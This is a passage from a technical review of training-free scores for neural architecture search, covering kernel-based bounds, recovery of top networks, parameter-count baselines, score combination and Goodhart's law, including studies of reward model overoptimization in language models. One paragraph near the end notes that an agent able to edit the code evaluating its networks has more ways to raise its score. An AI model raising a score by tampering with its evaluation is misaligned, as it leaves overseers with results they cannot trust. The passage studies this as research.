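Supporters of kernel scores can reply that a ranking only needs the right order. A formula could overestimate every network's training time a thousandfold and still put the fastest first. In Chen and colleagues' speed test, the bounds predicted the early order of three networks that were far too narrow for the theorem to apply.

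There is also some evidence that kernels can rank things correctly even when they get performance wrong. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2021) compared ordinary networks with linearised ones. A linearised network is a straight-line approximation of the real one around its starting weights, so its kernel never changes.

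One experiment relabelled the CIFAR-10 images using successive eigenvectors of a network's NTK, producing a series of tasks with decreasing eigenvalues that were steadily harder for the linearised network. Accuracy also fell along the series for the full, non-linearised networks, and ResNet-18, a common residual network, needed more training steps for the tasks with smaller eigenvalues. The NTK at initialisation therefore contains information about training speed.

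However, this experiment ranks tasks for a given network, whereas architecture search has to rank networks for a given task. The gap between real and linearised networks depended heavily on the architecture, the task and the amount of data. The linearised networks did much better on the eigenvector tasks, while the real ones did much better on another set of tasks where a flat boundary separates two classes. Suppose two linearised networks reach 60% and 65% accuracy, and the real versions gain 20 and 10 points. The real networks then reach 80% and 75%, so choosing by the kernels' accuracy would pick the worse network.

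Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on one of the harder eigenvector tasks, along with two linearised versions of it, one using the network's kernel from before training and the other using its kernel from after training. ResNet-18 and the version with the trained kernel both converged much faster than the version with the initial kernel. Much of ResNet-18's speed therefore came from changes in its kernel during training, which a score computed before training cannot measure.

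The faster kernel also had much lower test accuracy on that task. When the task was to separate five CIFAR-10 classes from the other five, kernel changes greatly improved some networks' accuracy. A network that adapts its kernel quickly may therefore end up more or less accurate, depending on the task.

When the training set was small, the weights moved less and the real and linearised networks performed similarly. Scores from the starting kernel may therefore be more reliable on small datasets, though this comparison did not test them as a way of choosing between architectures.

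Recent theoretical papers differ on how useful the kernel picture is. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes the NTK as a useful practical diagnostic, including for architecture search. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes the absence of feature learning as a key limitation. Feature learning means that the hidden layers change what they respond to during training.

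According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), practical networks often learn features, and their kernels move towards the target function. This can greatly reduce the data they need when the starting kernel is poorly suited to the task. A network with a poor starting score may therefore improve the most with training, which is a reason to expect some rankings to reverse.

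*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) disputes the usual claim that very wide networks learn no features. It defines features that evolve during training even though individual weights and neuron activations hardly change. This is a good reason not to dismiss the kernel regime as too simple, but it doesn't support using scores from untrained networks in the benchmarks, where the kernel itself changes during training.

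*Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) derives bounds from how far the trained network's gradients can be compressed. Convergence theory relies instead on the starting gradients giving a well-conditioned kernel that remains stable. The paper's theory requires neither infinite width nor a fixed kernel, but a score based on it would require training every candidate first.

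Researchers could test the reply about order with the training losses already recorded in NAS-Bench-201. They could compare the path rule's values with the number of epochs each network took to reach a given loss, which would show how well the bounds rank networks by training speed, separately from accuracy. They should compare only networks with the same number of convolutions, because the path rule is only meant for networks with equal numbers of learned layers.

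## Do training-free scores still work among the best architectures?

A score can have a high rank correlation with accuracy just by separating bad networks from decent ones. Suppose a score perfectly separates the better half of the networks from the worse half, but orders each half at random. Its Spearman correlation with accuracy is 0.75, which would be a good result for a training-free score on NAS-Bench-201. (In general, a score that sorts networks correctly into k equal groups and orders each group at random has a correlation of 1 − 1/k².) But someone who trained the 200 networks it ranked highest would be training a random sample of the better half, and should expect to find only two or three of the 100 best.

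### The first 200 choices

While developing their search method ZAPS, Touayouch and colleagues tested searching by scores alone. For each score, they trained the 200 highest-ranked networks in NAS-Bench-201 and counted how many of the benchmark's 100 best networks were among them.

They tried two scores separately. One was nwot, the score behind NAS-WOT. It records which neurons are active for each image in a batch, and is high when an untrained network responds differently to different images. The other was synflow, which needs no images. It feeds an input of ones through the network and adds up a gradient-based measure of how much each weight matters. They also tried several combinations of scores. Regret here is the accuracy gap between the best network in the space and the best one trained, as a percentage of the former:

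| Method | Top-100 recovery, CIFAR-10 | Regret, CIFAR-10 | Top-100 recovery, CIFAR-100 | Regret, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 1.4% | 0.66% | 1.4% | 1.66% |
| Nwot | 0% | 0.91% | 7% | 1.50% |
| Synflow | 22% | 0.00% | 36% | 0.03% |
| Product of ranks on all 13 scores | 0% | 1.34% | 6% | 1.50% |
| Sum of ranks on synflow, jacov and SNIP | 0% | 1.06% | 5% | 1.17% |

Touayouch and colleagues chose nwot because it had the highest rank correlation with CIFAR-10 accuracy of all 13 scores, at 0.775. But nwot found none of the 100 best networks, and the best network it found was worse than the best network random search found on average.

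With a Spearman correlation of 0.775, the 200 highest-scoring networks could have included many more of the 100 most accurate. Suppose score and accuracy were jointly normal, so that they agreed equally well all the way up the ranking. The Spearman correlation would then correspond to an ordinary correlation of 2 sin(π × 0.775/6), or about 0.79. The 100 most accurate networks lie on average 2.81 standard deviations above the mean accuracy, so their scores would average 0.79 × 2.81 = 2.22 standard deviations above the mean score. A network would need a score about 2.23 standard deviations above the mean to be among the top 200, so nearly half of the 100 would qualify. The full calculation gives about 48.

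Bad luck can't explain the difference between 48 and 0. NAS-Bench-201 contains many copies of the same designs, which tend to be chosen or missed together, but even 40 independent chances at nearly even odds would practically never all fail. The result looks much more like the example of the two halves, where a searcher expects to find two or three of the best networks and could easily find none. Nwot carries information about accuracy, but very little about which of the good networks are best.

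It is less clear whether nwot leads a search away from the best networks. Its regret on CIFAR-10 was about one standard deviation worse than the average for random search, so some random searches did just as badly. On CIFAR-100, nwot did slightly better than random search on both measures.

Synflow did much better. Its first 200 choices included a network practically equal to the best in the space on both datasets. Its rank correlation on CIFAR-10 is between 0.68 and 0.73, lower than nwot's, so choosing between the two scores by rank correlation would have meant picking the wrong one. Synflow still recovered only 22 of the top 100 networks, whereas the joint normal pattern would give 36 to 42 at such correlations. It also recovered fewer of the best networks than TPE, the general-purpose optimiser that Touayouch and colleagues used for comparison.

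### Why the top is harder to rank

Li and colleagues looked for the same weakness on NAS-Bench-201 and found that nearly all scores correlated with accuracy sharply less when only the most accurate 5% of networks were kept. Most scores also correlated less with accuracy among the best networks in the benchmark that varies layer sizes. They call this a fundamental drawback, since these are the networks a search is meant to find.

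Some of that drop is unavoidable because the best architectures have similar accuracies. Under the joint normal pattern, a correlation of 0.79 over the whole space falls to about 0.4 in the top 5%, even though the score is no worse there than elsewhere. A drop in correlation is weaker evidence against a score than nwot's failure to find any of the top 100, because the figure of 48 already allows for this effect. The same caution applies to the unstable correlations that Mok and colleagues found within individual tenths of the accuracy range.

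Specific errors in the scores probably explain more. According to *Evaluating Efficient Performance Estimators of Neural Architectures* (2020), two scores wrongly rank 1×1 convolutions above 3×3 ones on NAS-Bench-201: one of the same type as nwot, and jacov, which compares how a network's output reacts to small changes in different images. Only 15.8% of the networks in the first score's top 5% were actually among the best 5%, and only 8.7% of those in jacov's. Random choice would give 5%, while a shared-weight network trained for 1,000 epochs reached 53.3%. This error matters little among weaker networks, where any convolution beats none, but it can rank the best cells below hundreds of mediocre ones.

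The same paper found a different error in SNIP and two other gradient-based scores. All three gave their top rank to a cell made of three 3×3 convolutions in a chain with no skip connections, in which gradients explode. The path rule ranks this sequential network last among its three examples, so a convergence bound would have been a useful check on these scores.

Such errors matter most to someone who trains only one network. Li and colleagues took the highest-scoring network in NAS-Bench-201 under each score. The networks from five gradient-based scores all had 60.02% accuracy on CIFAR-100, and the one from synflow had 62.22%, while the best network in the space had 73.51%. In Touayouch and colleagues' test, however, the 200 networks with the highest synflow scores included one that was almost as good as the best. The two teams may have implemented synflow differently, but the contrast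 is a good reason to use a score to draw up a shortlist and then train the networks on it.

### Parameter count as a baseline

In Li and colleagues' comparison, the network with the most weights reached 71.11% accuracy on CIFAR-100, higher than the network ranked first by any proposed score. Counting weights takes almost no computation and requires no theory, so a more elaborate score should at least beat it.

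Krishnakumar, White and colleagues (2022) made this comparison on a large scale in *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero*, computing 13 scores for about 44,800 networks across 28 combinations of search space and task. Two of the scores, the number of weights and the number of arithmetic operations, simply measure a network's size. Nwot and the number of operations had the highest rank correlations across the benchmarks. SNIP and GraSP did well on NAS-Bench-201, but on the other benchmarks both measures of size beat them on average. Almost every score works on NAS-Bench-201, so testing a new score only there could easily make it look better than it is.

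Some scores turned out to be largely measures of size themselves. The table gives their ordinary (Pearson) correlations with the number of weights, with accuracy itself for comparison:

| Score | NAS-Bench-101 | DARTS space |
|---|---|---|
| Nwot | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Zen-score | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Synflow | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| SNIP | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Jacov | −0.18 | −0.10 |
| Validation accuracy | 0.09 | 0.47 |

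In the DARTS space, nwot and Zen-score add little information beyond a count of the weights. Krishnakumar and colleagues also tried to remove biases from the scores by dividing each score by the quantity it was biased towards, plus a constant. Reducing synflow's bias towards cells with more operations raised its correlation with accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 0.68 to 0.71. Removing nwot's bias towards convolutions over pooling in the DARTS space lowered its correlation from 0.49 to 0.03. The division is crude and may also have removed useful information, but the result suggests that nwot's correlation with accuracy in that space came mostly from favouring cells with more convolutions.

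Size can't fully explain differences in accuracy, because it ignores wiring. In NAS-Bench-201, the number of weights depends only on how many 3×3 and how many 1×1 convolutions a cell contains, so it takes just 28 values across 15,625 cells. Even this coarse measure has a rank correlation with accuracy above 0.7, which reflects the benchmark as much as the scores.

### One protocol for all the scores

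Published correlations are hard to compare because researchers use different samples, settings and versions of each score. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRA-NAS*, reran most of the scores themselves under one protocol. They used four search spaces, including TransNAS-Bench-101, whose networks perform several vision tasks, and the benchmark that varies only layer sizes. These are some of their Spearman correlations:

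| Score | NAS-Bench-201 | NAS-Bench-101 | TransNAS-Bench-101 | Layer sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0.724 | 0.397 | 0.510 | 0.824 |
| Nwot | 0.759 | 0.309 | 0.469 | 0.488 |
| Synflow | 0.759 | 0.344 | 0.555 | 0.891 |
| TE-NAS | 0.712 | 0.296 | 0.295 | 0.205 |
| ZiCo | 0.790 | 0.621 | 0.568 | 0.841 |

TE-NAS, which uses the condition number from convergence theory, did worse than counting weights in all four spaces. This is strong evidence against using it as a general-purpose ranking. Yang and colleagues conclude that no single score reliably beats counting weights in every type of space. In their results, however, ZiCo beat counting weights in all four, although by only 0.017 where layer sizes vary.

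Their results on NAS-Bench-201 also show that a score can rank networks much better overall without changing the final choice. In each of five runs, they drew 3,000 networks at random and selected the one each score ranked highest. The number of weights, the number of operations, GradSign, ZiCo and SWAP gave exactly the same average accuracies (93.71% on CIFAR-10, 70.73% on CIFAR-100 and 42.80% on the reduced ImageNet) and the same standard deviations, so all five almost certainly ranked the same network first in every run. Yet their rank correlations on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.753 for the number of weights to 0.882 for SWAP.

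Designers of newer scores know about the problem. Peng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Neural Network Evaluation with Sample-Wise Activation Patterns*, present SWAP as a count of the distinct patterns in which neurons respond to a batch of inputs. They report a correlation of 0.93 with CIFAR-10 accuracy in the DARTS space, but acknowledge that training-free scores tend to favour larger networks. As a remedy they multiply the score by

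e^(−(number of weights − μ)²/σ),

which is highest for networks with μ weights. The user has to choose μ and σ, and if σ is small, the adjusted score mainly measures how close a network is to the chosen size. An earlier publication gave the adjusted score a correlation of 0.77 on NAS-Bench-101. Yang and colleagues got only 0.40 when they tried to reproduce it, about the same as for the number of weights.

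Counting weights can also fail. *AZ-NAS* (Lee and Ham, 2024) compares methods for choosing a mobile network for ImageNet within a budget of about 450 million operations. The network chosen by number of weights reached 63.5% accuracy, while the network chosen by ZiCo reached 78.1%. In another space of mobile networks, Li and colleagues found that choosing by NTK condition number gave 73.63% accuracy on ImageNet and choosing by number of weights gave 72.87%. The score from convergence theory did slightly better there, but its search took 37 GPU hours instead of two minutes.

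The most informative test of a theory about wiring, such as the path rule, would compare networks of equal size. NAS-Bench-201 has 540 cells with exactly three 3×3 convolutions and no 1×1 convolutions. These cells all have the same number of weights, so any score that ranks them correctly must be measuring something other than size.

### Why combining scores can make the choice worse

If each score has its own errors, averaging several might cancel them out. How well this works depends on how far the scores share the same errors. If k scores have errors of variance 1 and every pair of errors has correlation c, the error of their average has variance

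(1 + (k − 1)c)/k.

Averaging 13 scores with independent errors reduces the error variance to about 0.08 of a single score's. If each pair of errors has correlation c = 0.8, the ratio is about 0.82, so averaging removes less than a fifth of the variance.

The formula explains why combining scores may not help much, but Touayouch and colleagues found that it made the results far worse. On CIFAR-10, Synflow alone recovered 22% of the top 100 architectures, while summing its ranks with those of jacov and SNIP recovered none. They attribute this to correlated scores reinforcing one another's errors. However, all three scores pass their own filter for redundancy, which rejects any pair with a correlation of 0.85 or more.

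A simpler explanation is that synflow works among the best networks but jacov and SNIP don't, and their ranks outweigh synflow's when the three are added. Suppose synflow ranks an excellent network 10th, but jacov ranks it 3,000th and SNIP 2,000th. Its ranks add up to 5,010, so it finishes behind a mediocre network that ranks 1,500th on all three, for a total of 4,500.

The damage may not show in the rank correlation. *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Weighted Response Correlation* reports that a majority vote of the same three scores had a correlation of 0.750 over all of NAS-Bench-201, slightly higher than synflow's 0.739. Voting is not quite the same as adding ranks, but a researcher who looked only at correlations would probably have thought the combination was an improvement.

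Combining scores by vote can also lower the correlation. The paper's own score, WRCor, reached 0.812 alone but 0.799 in a vote with synflow and jacov. In a random sample of 1,000 networks, the vote had seemed clearly better (0.851 against 0.811), so even the benefit of combining scores has to be tested on a large number of networks.

### Combinations that help

Combining works better when the scores measure different things. Lee and Ham designed AZ-NAS around four of them:

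- *Expressivity* measures how evenly a network's features spread over the available directions.
- *Progressivity* measures whether that spread grows from one block of layers to the next.
- *Trainability* measures whether gradients keep a stable size as they pass through the network.
- *Complexity* is the number of arithmetic operations.

On CIFAR-10, the best of these four scores had a Kendall's tau of 0.578 alone, and all four together had 0.741. Combining them therefore raised the share of architecture pairs ranked in the right order from about 79% to 87%. Trainability was the weakest score by itself, with a tau of 0.349, but it was the least correlated with the others. Adding it to expressivity and complexity raised tau from 0.674 to 0.731, while adding progressivity, a much better score by itself, raised it only to 0.683.

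How the scores are combined also matters. AZ-NAS ranks m networks from 1 (worst) to m (best) on each score and adds up log(rank/m). With 1,000 networks and two scores, a network ranked 500 on both and one ranked 999 and 1 have the same sum of ranks. Their sums of logarithms are −1.4 and −6.9, so the second network is placed far below the first. Penalising a single very low rank this heavily makes sense if one serious defect can ruin a network. Adding the ranks directly lowered tau from 0.741 to 0.697.

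The improvement in ranking only partly led to better choices of network. In Lee and Ham's experiments, the networks AZ-NAS picked averaged 93.53% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while those picked by number of weights averaged 93.50%. The gain on CIFAR-100 was also negligible, but on the reduced ImageNet it was 3.5 points. When Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison, AZ-NAS was still about two points ahead on the reduced ImageNet but slightly behind on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

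Yang and colleagues combine the number of weights, synflow, jacov and two of the AZ-NAS scores, dropping any score that clearly contradicts the others, as jacov did on NAS-Bench-101. Their combination has an average rank correlation of 0.927 on NAS-Bench-201, the highest of any training-free method in their comparison. But where only layer sizes vary, it reaches 0.747, below the 0.824 for the number of weights alone, because the scores that measure wiring reduce the influence of those that measure size.

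A more practical test was less encouraging. Yang and colleagues had each method choose one cell from a pool of 100,000 in the DARTS space, then trained each chosen cell five times. The average CIFAR-10 error was 3.11% for AZ-NAS, 3.04% for their own combination and 3.09% for a cell picked at random. One cell per method is a small sample, but these high-ranking combinations did not measurably beat random choice in a space where most cells are decent.

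### Adding some training

CoRA-NAS's second stage chose a better cell, with an error of 2.81%. This stage trains a sample of networks briefly, extrapolates their learning curves, and fits a model that predicts where the combined score is wrong. On NAS-Bench-201 it trains 1,000 networks for 30 epochs, which takes as much computation as training 150 networks fully. The average rank correlation rose only from 0.927 to 0.946, but the accuracy of the chosen CIFAR-100 network rose from 71.09% to 73.32%, almost the best in the samples.

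Trained networks can also be used to learn how much weight to give each score. Krishnakumar and colleagues fitted a prediction model to 100 trained networks and tested it on 1,000 others. On NAS-Bench-201 with CIFAR-100, its rank correlation was 0.640 with only the wiring as input, 0.907 with only the 13 scores, and 0.908 with both. When Touayouch and colleagues combined the same set of scores on CIFAR-10 by just multiplying the ranks, they recovered none of the top 100 networks. The scores did help the full ZAPS search to recover more than half. These results support a view described in the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), that such scores are "weak learners" to combine with other techniques.

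A ranking that is good overall can still put a bad network first, even when it uses some training. In the space of layer sizes, the second stage of CoRA-NAS raised the average rank correlation from 0.747 to 0.894. But on CIFAR-100, the network it ranked first had an accuracy of 67.60%, because one early learning curve was misleading, while the training-free combination had picked a network with 70.12%. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend briefly training a shortlist of the highest-ranked networks before choosing one. Doing this with the training-free ranking gave a network with 70.24% accuracy.

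## What happens when a search procedure maximises a proxy

A search that keeps the highest-scoring network tends to keep one whose score is too high for its quality. This happens even if the score is right on average, and the excess grows as the search considers more candidates. It is one form of Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control.

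### Four kinds of failure

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its link with the real goal:

- *Regressional*: the proxy is the goal plus some noise, so choosing a high value also chooses favourable noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone.
- *Extremal*: the search reaches cases unlike those in which people observed the relationship. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, for example.
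- *Causal*: someone changes the proxy without changing the goal, like a teacher who alters the grades. Multiplying a network's final features by 10 multiplies the smallest eigenvalue of its NNGP kernel by 100, but the network can still represent only the same functions.
- *Adversarial*: someone with different aims exploits the proxy. In a well-known and possibly untrue story, British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras.

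Regressional and extremal failures need nothing more than selection, so any architecture search is open to them.

### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studied the regressional case. Suppose three options are each worth 0, and an analyst estimates each value with an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With 30 options the disappointment is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011). With 15,625 options, the number of cells in NAS-Bench-201, it would be about 4.

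The disappointment shrinks when the options differ more in true value. In Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their simulation results, it falls to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, the disappointment is 0.07 and the analyst picks the best option 98% of the time. The best architectures in a search space are usually very close in true value, so choosing among them should produce a disappointment near the top of this range.

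The simplest model of a training-free score is

score = quality + error,

where quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A network with score s then has an expected quality of s/2. The two parts have the same distribution, so on average each accounts for half of the total. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for other variances:

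expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

With equal variances, the score has a rank correlation of 0.69 with quality, similar to the better scores on NAS-Bench-201. If a search scores 10,000 networks, the highest-scoring one has an average score of 5.4 but an average quality of only 2.7, half its score. That is still far above the average network, though the best of the 10,000 would have a quality of about 3.9. In this model, scoring more networks always raises the expected quality of the one selected.

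Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with prior knowledge before choosing. Here that means halving every score, which gives a realistic forecast but still ranks the same network first. The order can change when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose one network's score is 2.4, the average of three training runs, with an error variance of 1. Another scores 3.0 in a single run, with an error variance of 3. Their expected qualities are 1.2 and 0.75, so the first is the better choice.

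*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) reports that, in tests at Meta, a correction of this general type reduced bias more than existing methods, even when the data departed substantially from the correction's assumptions. For a training-free score, though, nobody can know the error variance without training some networks.

### When a few errors are enormous

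The reassuring result about more searching depends on how the errors are distributed. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose quality is distributed as before, but the chance that an error exceeds t is 1/t² for every t above 1. Among 10,000 networks, the largest error will be around 100, while quality runs only from about −4 to 4. The winner is therefore nearly always the network with the largest error, whatever its quality.

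The table gives the winner's expected quality under both kinds of error:

| Networks scored | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.03 |

When the score's errors are heavy-tailed, scoring 10,000 networks instead of 100 leads to a worse choice, and the network with the highest score is practically average. If the errors are independent of quality, its expected quality can't fall below average, because a better network always has at least as good a chance of winning as a worse one. A worse-than-average winner can be expected only if the score overrates bad networks more than good ones.

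El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal determines how severe Goodhart's law is. They call the law "weak" when over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal and "strong" when it harms the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalises the law without assuming independence.

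Something like a heavy tail does occur in architecture search. For example, the network that ranked first on the three gradient-based scores was a chain of convolutions with exploding gradients, which can make such scores extremely large. Taking the logarithm of the score would not help, because the same network would still rank first.

### The all-skip optimum

An error can also depend on the design itself, so that a search moves steadily towards bad networks. The path rule of Chen and colleagues shows how this could happen. Rearranged, the rule has one term for each path:

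λ ≤ Σ (1 − f^(d_p)(ρ)),

where d_p is the number of learned layers on path p and ρ is the correlation between two inputs. For uncorrelated inputs, a path contributes 1 if it has no learned layers, 0.68 if it has one, 0.51 if it has two and 0.40 if it has three. The order is the same for any other correlation below 1, because every learned layer makes two inputs more alike.

For a fixed number of paths, the sum is therefore largest when no path has a learned layer. A procedure that maximised it without restrictions would put a skip connection on every edge it used. The graph would then add up copies of its input, and the output layer would take a weighted sum of the input numbers. The result would be a linear model, which cannot detect whether exactly one of two pixels is bright.

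Dividing by the number of paths, which corrects for the size of the kernel matrix, doesn't solve the problem, because an all-skip network has the highest possible value per path. If the search can also add nodes, the limit can grow without bound. A graph with nodes numbered from 0 to H has up to 2^(H−1) paths, so an all-skip network with 11 nodes can have 512 paths and, for uncorrelated inputs, a limit of 512, even though it is still linear.

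This follows from the formula. Chen and colleagues use their theory in a search only to discard extreme designs. DARTS did choose an all-skip cell on NAS-Bench-201, but it was not maximising this bound.

Manheim and Garrabrant would call this an extremal failure due to "model insufficiency", meaning the proxy leaves out something that hardly varies among the cases people first looked at. The path rule leaves out which functions a network can represent. This matters less when comparing networks that each have three learned layers, but the limit on what it can represent is the main defect of the network that maximises the proxy.

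### DeepMAD's limit on depth

Maximising a different theoretical quantity leads to networks that are far too deep. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *DeepMAD*, choose a network's depth and layer widths by maximising its entropy, which they use as a measure of how much the network can express. For a plain fully connected network,

entropy = output width × (sum of log(width) over all layers).

Entropy grows in proportion to the number of layers but only with the logarithm of their width. A million weights can form either 100 layers of 100 neurons or 10,000 layers of 10 neurons. If both networks have the same output width, the second has 50 times the entropy of the first.

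The second network would also be nearly impossible to train. Shen and colleagues explain that in an overly deep network with random weights, a small disturbance in an early layer grows exponentially by the time it reaches the output, and gradients cannot travel back effectively. They therefore maximise entropy subject to a cap on depth divided by average width. They take this ratio from earlier theory, in which a network behaves like a single linear layer when the ratio is near zero and chaotically when it is very large.

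To test the idea, 65 networks with the same number of weights and operations but different depths were generated and trained on CIFAR-100. Entropy rose steadily with the ratio, while accuracy peaked at a ratio of about 0.5. Entropy and accuracy had a Kendall's tau of 0.77 among networks near that value, but no clear relationship among networks near 1.0.

The pattern was similar on ImageNet. For networks the size of ResNet-18, accuracy was 76.9% at a ratio of 0.1, 77.7% at 0.3, 77.5% at 0.5 and 75.7% at 0.7. ResNet-18 itself, with a ratio of 0.01, reached 72.2% under the same training. The method therefore clearly improved on a standard design, but only with a suitable cap. Because entropy keeps rising with the ratio, the maximum lies at the cap, so the choice of cap largely determines the network's depth. Shen and colleagues chose it by training networks at several values, and the best was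 0.3 for this family and 0.5 for a family of mobile networks.

### How quality rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues measured this pattern in much more detail, using language models. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements to study this would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then used the labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The small models were the proxies, and the large model's score counted as true quality.

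In one set of experiments, they generated n answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, much as a search keeps the network with the highest training-free score. They measured the amount of selection by

d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n),

and found that true quality followed

quality = d × (α − βd),

with coefficients that depend on the reward model. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Quality then starts at 0, peaks at 1 when n is about 150, and falls to 0.78 when n is 15,625. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

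Quality also rose and then fell when the proxy score was the reward in reinforcement learning. Larger reward models and more labels gave better results. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that a larger reward model is not always feasible and proposes using several reward models together. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), other researchers have found the same rise and fall with training methods that have no separate reward model.

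Gao and colleagues think the main cause of the fall is extremal, meaning that selection favours answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the model may keep scoring longer answers higher after the extra length stops helping. Independent, normally distributed errors cannot produce the fall, because if the errors were of that kind, true quality would always rise with the score.

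These curves don't show where the peak lies in an architecture search, because a training-free score is a different kind of proxy. The closest evidence for architectures is DeepMAD's accuracy curve and Zela and colleagues' finding that, in a small search space, DARTS chose worse networks after about 40 epochs. The problem may also not show up on the standard benchmarks. NAS-Bench-201 has only 15,625 cells, all built from the same few parts, so a search there can't move as far from familiar designs as it could in the DARTS space, which has 242 billion cells.

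### Searching for a better score

If a score fails in a known way, researchers can replace it, and some now use a search procedure to find the replacement. This adds another round of selection. The procedure picks a score because it agrees with a benchmark, and someone then picks a network because its value on that score is high.

*Bi-EZP* (Lai, Lai and Liu, 2026) uses a language model to write short programs that combine four training-free scores, including nwot and a variant of ZiCo. For the main benchmark, a numerical optimiser tunes each program's constants on 800 trained networks, and the procedure ranks the programs by their Kendall's tau on another 200. It keeps the 20 best programs, uses the language model to write variations of them, and repeats this for 20 generations. The search covers 420 programs, with up to 1,500 settings of the constants for each.

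Lai and colleagues acknowledge that this process is not training-free, because it learns from the accuracies of trained networks. In a new search space, someone would have to train networks to get those accuracies. Training 1,000 CIFAR-10 classifiers at 0.7 GPU hours each takes about 29 GPU days. If those were random cells from NAS-Bench-201, the best of them would already rank, on average, about 16th out of 15,625.

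The chosen program reached a tau of 0.809 on CIFAR-10, against 0.782 for ECP, an earlier formula that combines the same four scores. Some of that improvement may be due to the optimiser's curse. In one CIFAR-10 run, the best program had a tau of 0.826 on the 200 networks used to choose it. That is only slightly higher than 0.809, and the two figures may come from different runs.

Choosing the search settings by their results is a further form of selection. When Lai and colleagues increased the search from 20 generations to 50, tau rose from 0.791 to 0.794 on CIFAR-100 but fell from 0.775 to 0.751 on the reduced ImageNet. With only one result per setting, the fall could be due to over-optimisation or chance. They kept 20 generations because it gave the best balance of results, so their reported figures were also selected and are probably slightly too high.

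A stricter test is to apply a program, unchanged, to a search space it wasn't developed on. Lai and colleagues did this with five of the NDS spaces. The average tau was 0.557 for programs developed on the same space and 0.515 for programs developed on another one, compared with 0.364 for counting weights. This is good evidence that the programs capture something general about image classifiers built from cells, though the test doesn't cover other kinds of network.

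The improvement in ranking hardly improved the network that the search finally chose. In the DARTS space, the search guided by Bi-EZP found a network with 2.47% error on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.52% for ECP, a difference of five test images. On ImageNet, both had 24.7% error.

### Language models that design the networks

In the search that Adhikari and colleagues studied, three language models wrote 3,300 networks over 22 rounds for six datasets. A network was added to the models' training data if it passed an accuracy threshold after one epoch and was not too similar to earlier ones. Average accuracy after one epoch rose from about 62% to 68%.

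Adhikari and colleagues prove that average quality does not fall from one round to the next, apart from sampling error. The proof depends on an assumption about fine-tuning that they say cannot currently be verified. More importantly, they define quality as accuracy after one epoch, so the theorem applies only to the proxy. The 50-epoch runs covered only the top networks, so they cannot show whether average accuracy after longer training also rose over the 22 rounds.

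Those top networks suggest that the search was partly selecting for easy tasks. All of DeepSeek's and 45% of Mistral's classified handwritten digits, although the search covered six datasets. Even a mediocre design can classify digits accurately after one epoch, so a ranking by raw accuracy across datasets puts digit classifiers near the top. Comparing each network only with others trained on the same dataset would remove this effect. Adhikari and colleagues advise users to watch which datasets the accepted networks come from.

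Fine-tuning also changes which networks the language models propose. By the twenty-second round, the models have learned to write networks that do well on the one-epoch test, so the test may no longer rank networks accurately, even if it did in the first round.

This can happen even when a language model does not exploit the score on purpose. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak for adversarial strategies, so they did not expect such effects in their own experiments, but they warned that their curves might not hold for more capable models. An agent that can edit the code that evaluates its networks has more ways to raise a score than one that can only propose designs.

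### Constraints and limited search

A constraint helps if it keeps the search among networks for which the score works. Fixing the number of learned layers rules out the all-skip network, and DeepMAD's cap rules out networks with thousands of narrow layers. But if the score keeps improving up to the limit, the search will stop at the limit, wherever that is. A designer who maximised the path rule while requiring at least three learned layers would get exactly three. Choosing a good limit therefore requires results from some trained networks.

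Combining two scores with opposite biases could also limit the effect of each bias. Convergence bounds favour short paths and entropy favours depth, so a network that scored well on both would at least avoid the two extremes.

Scoring fewer networks reduces the damage from heavy-tailed errors, but it leads to a worse choice when the errors are normal. In the earlier example, scoring 100 networks instead of 10,000 raises the expected quality of the top-scoring network from 0.03 to 0.3 if the errors are heavy-tailed, and lowers it from 2.7 to 1.8 if they are normal. Someone who doesn't know which kind of errors the score has therefore can't tell how many networks to score.

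Gao and colleagues tried a softer limit, a penalty for moving away from the original language model. The penalty did not raise true quality at any given distance from that model. Its effect was like stopping training early, although they caution that this result may depend on their settings.

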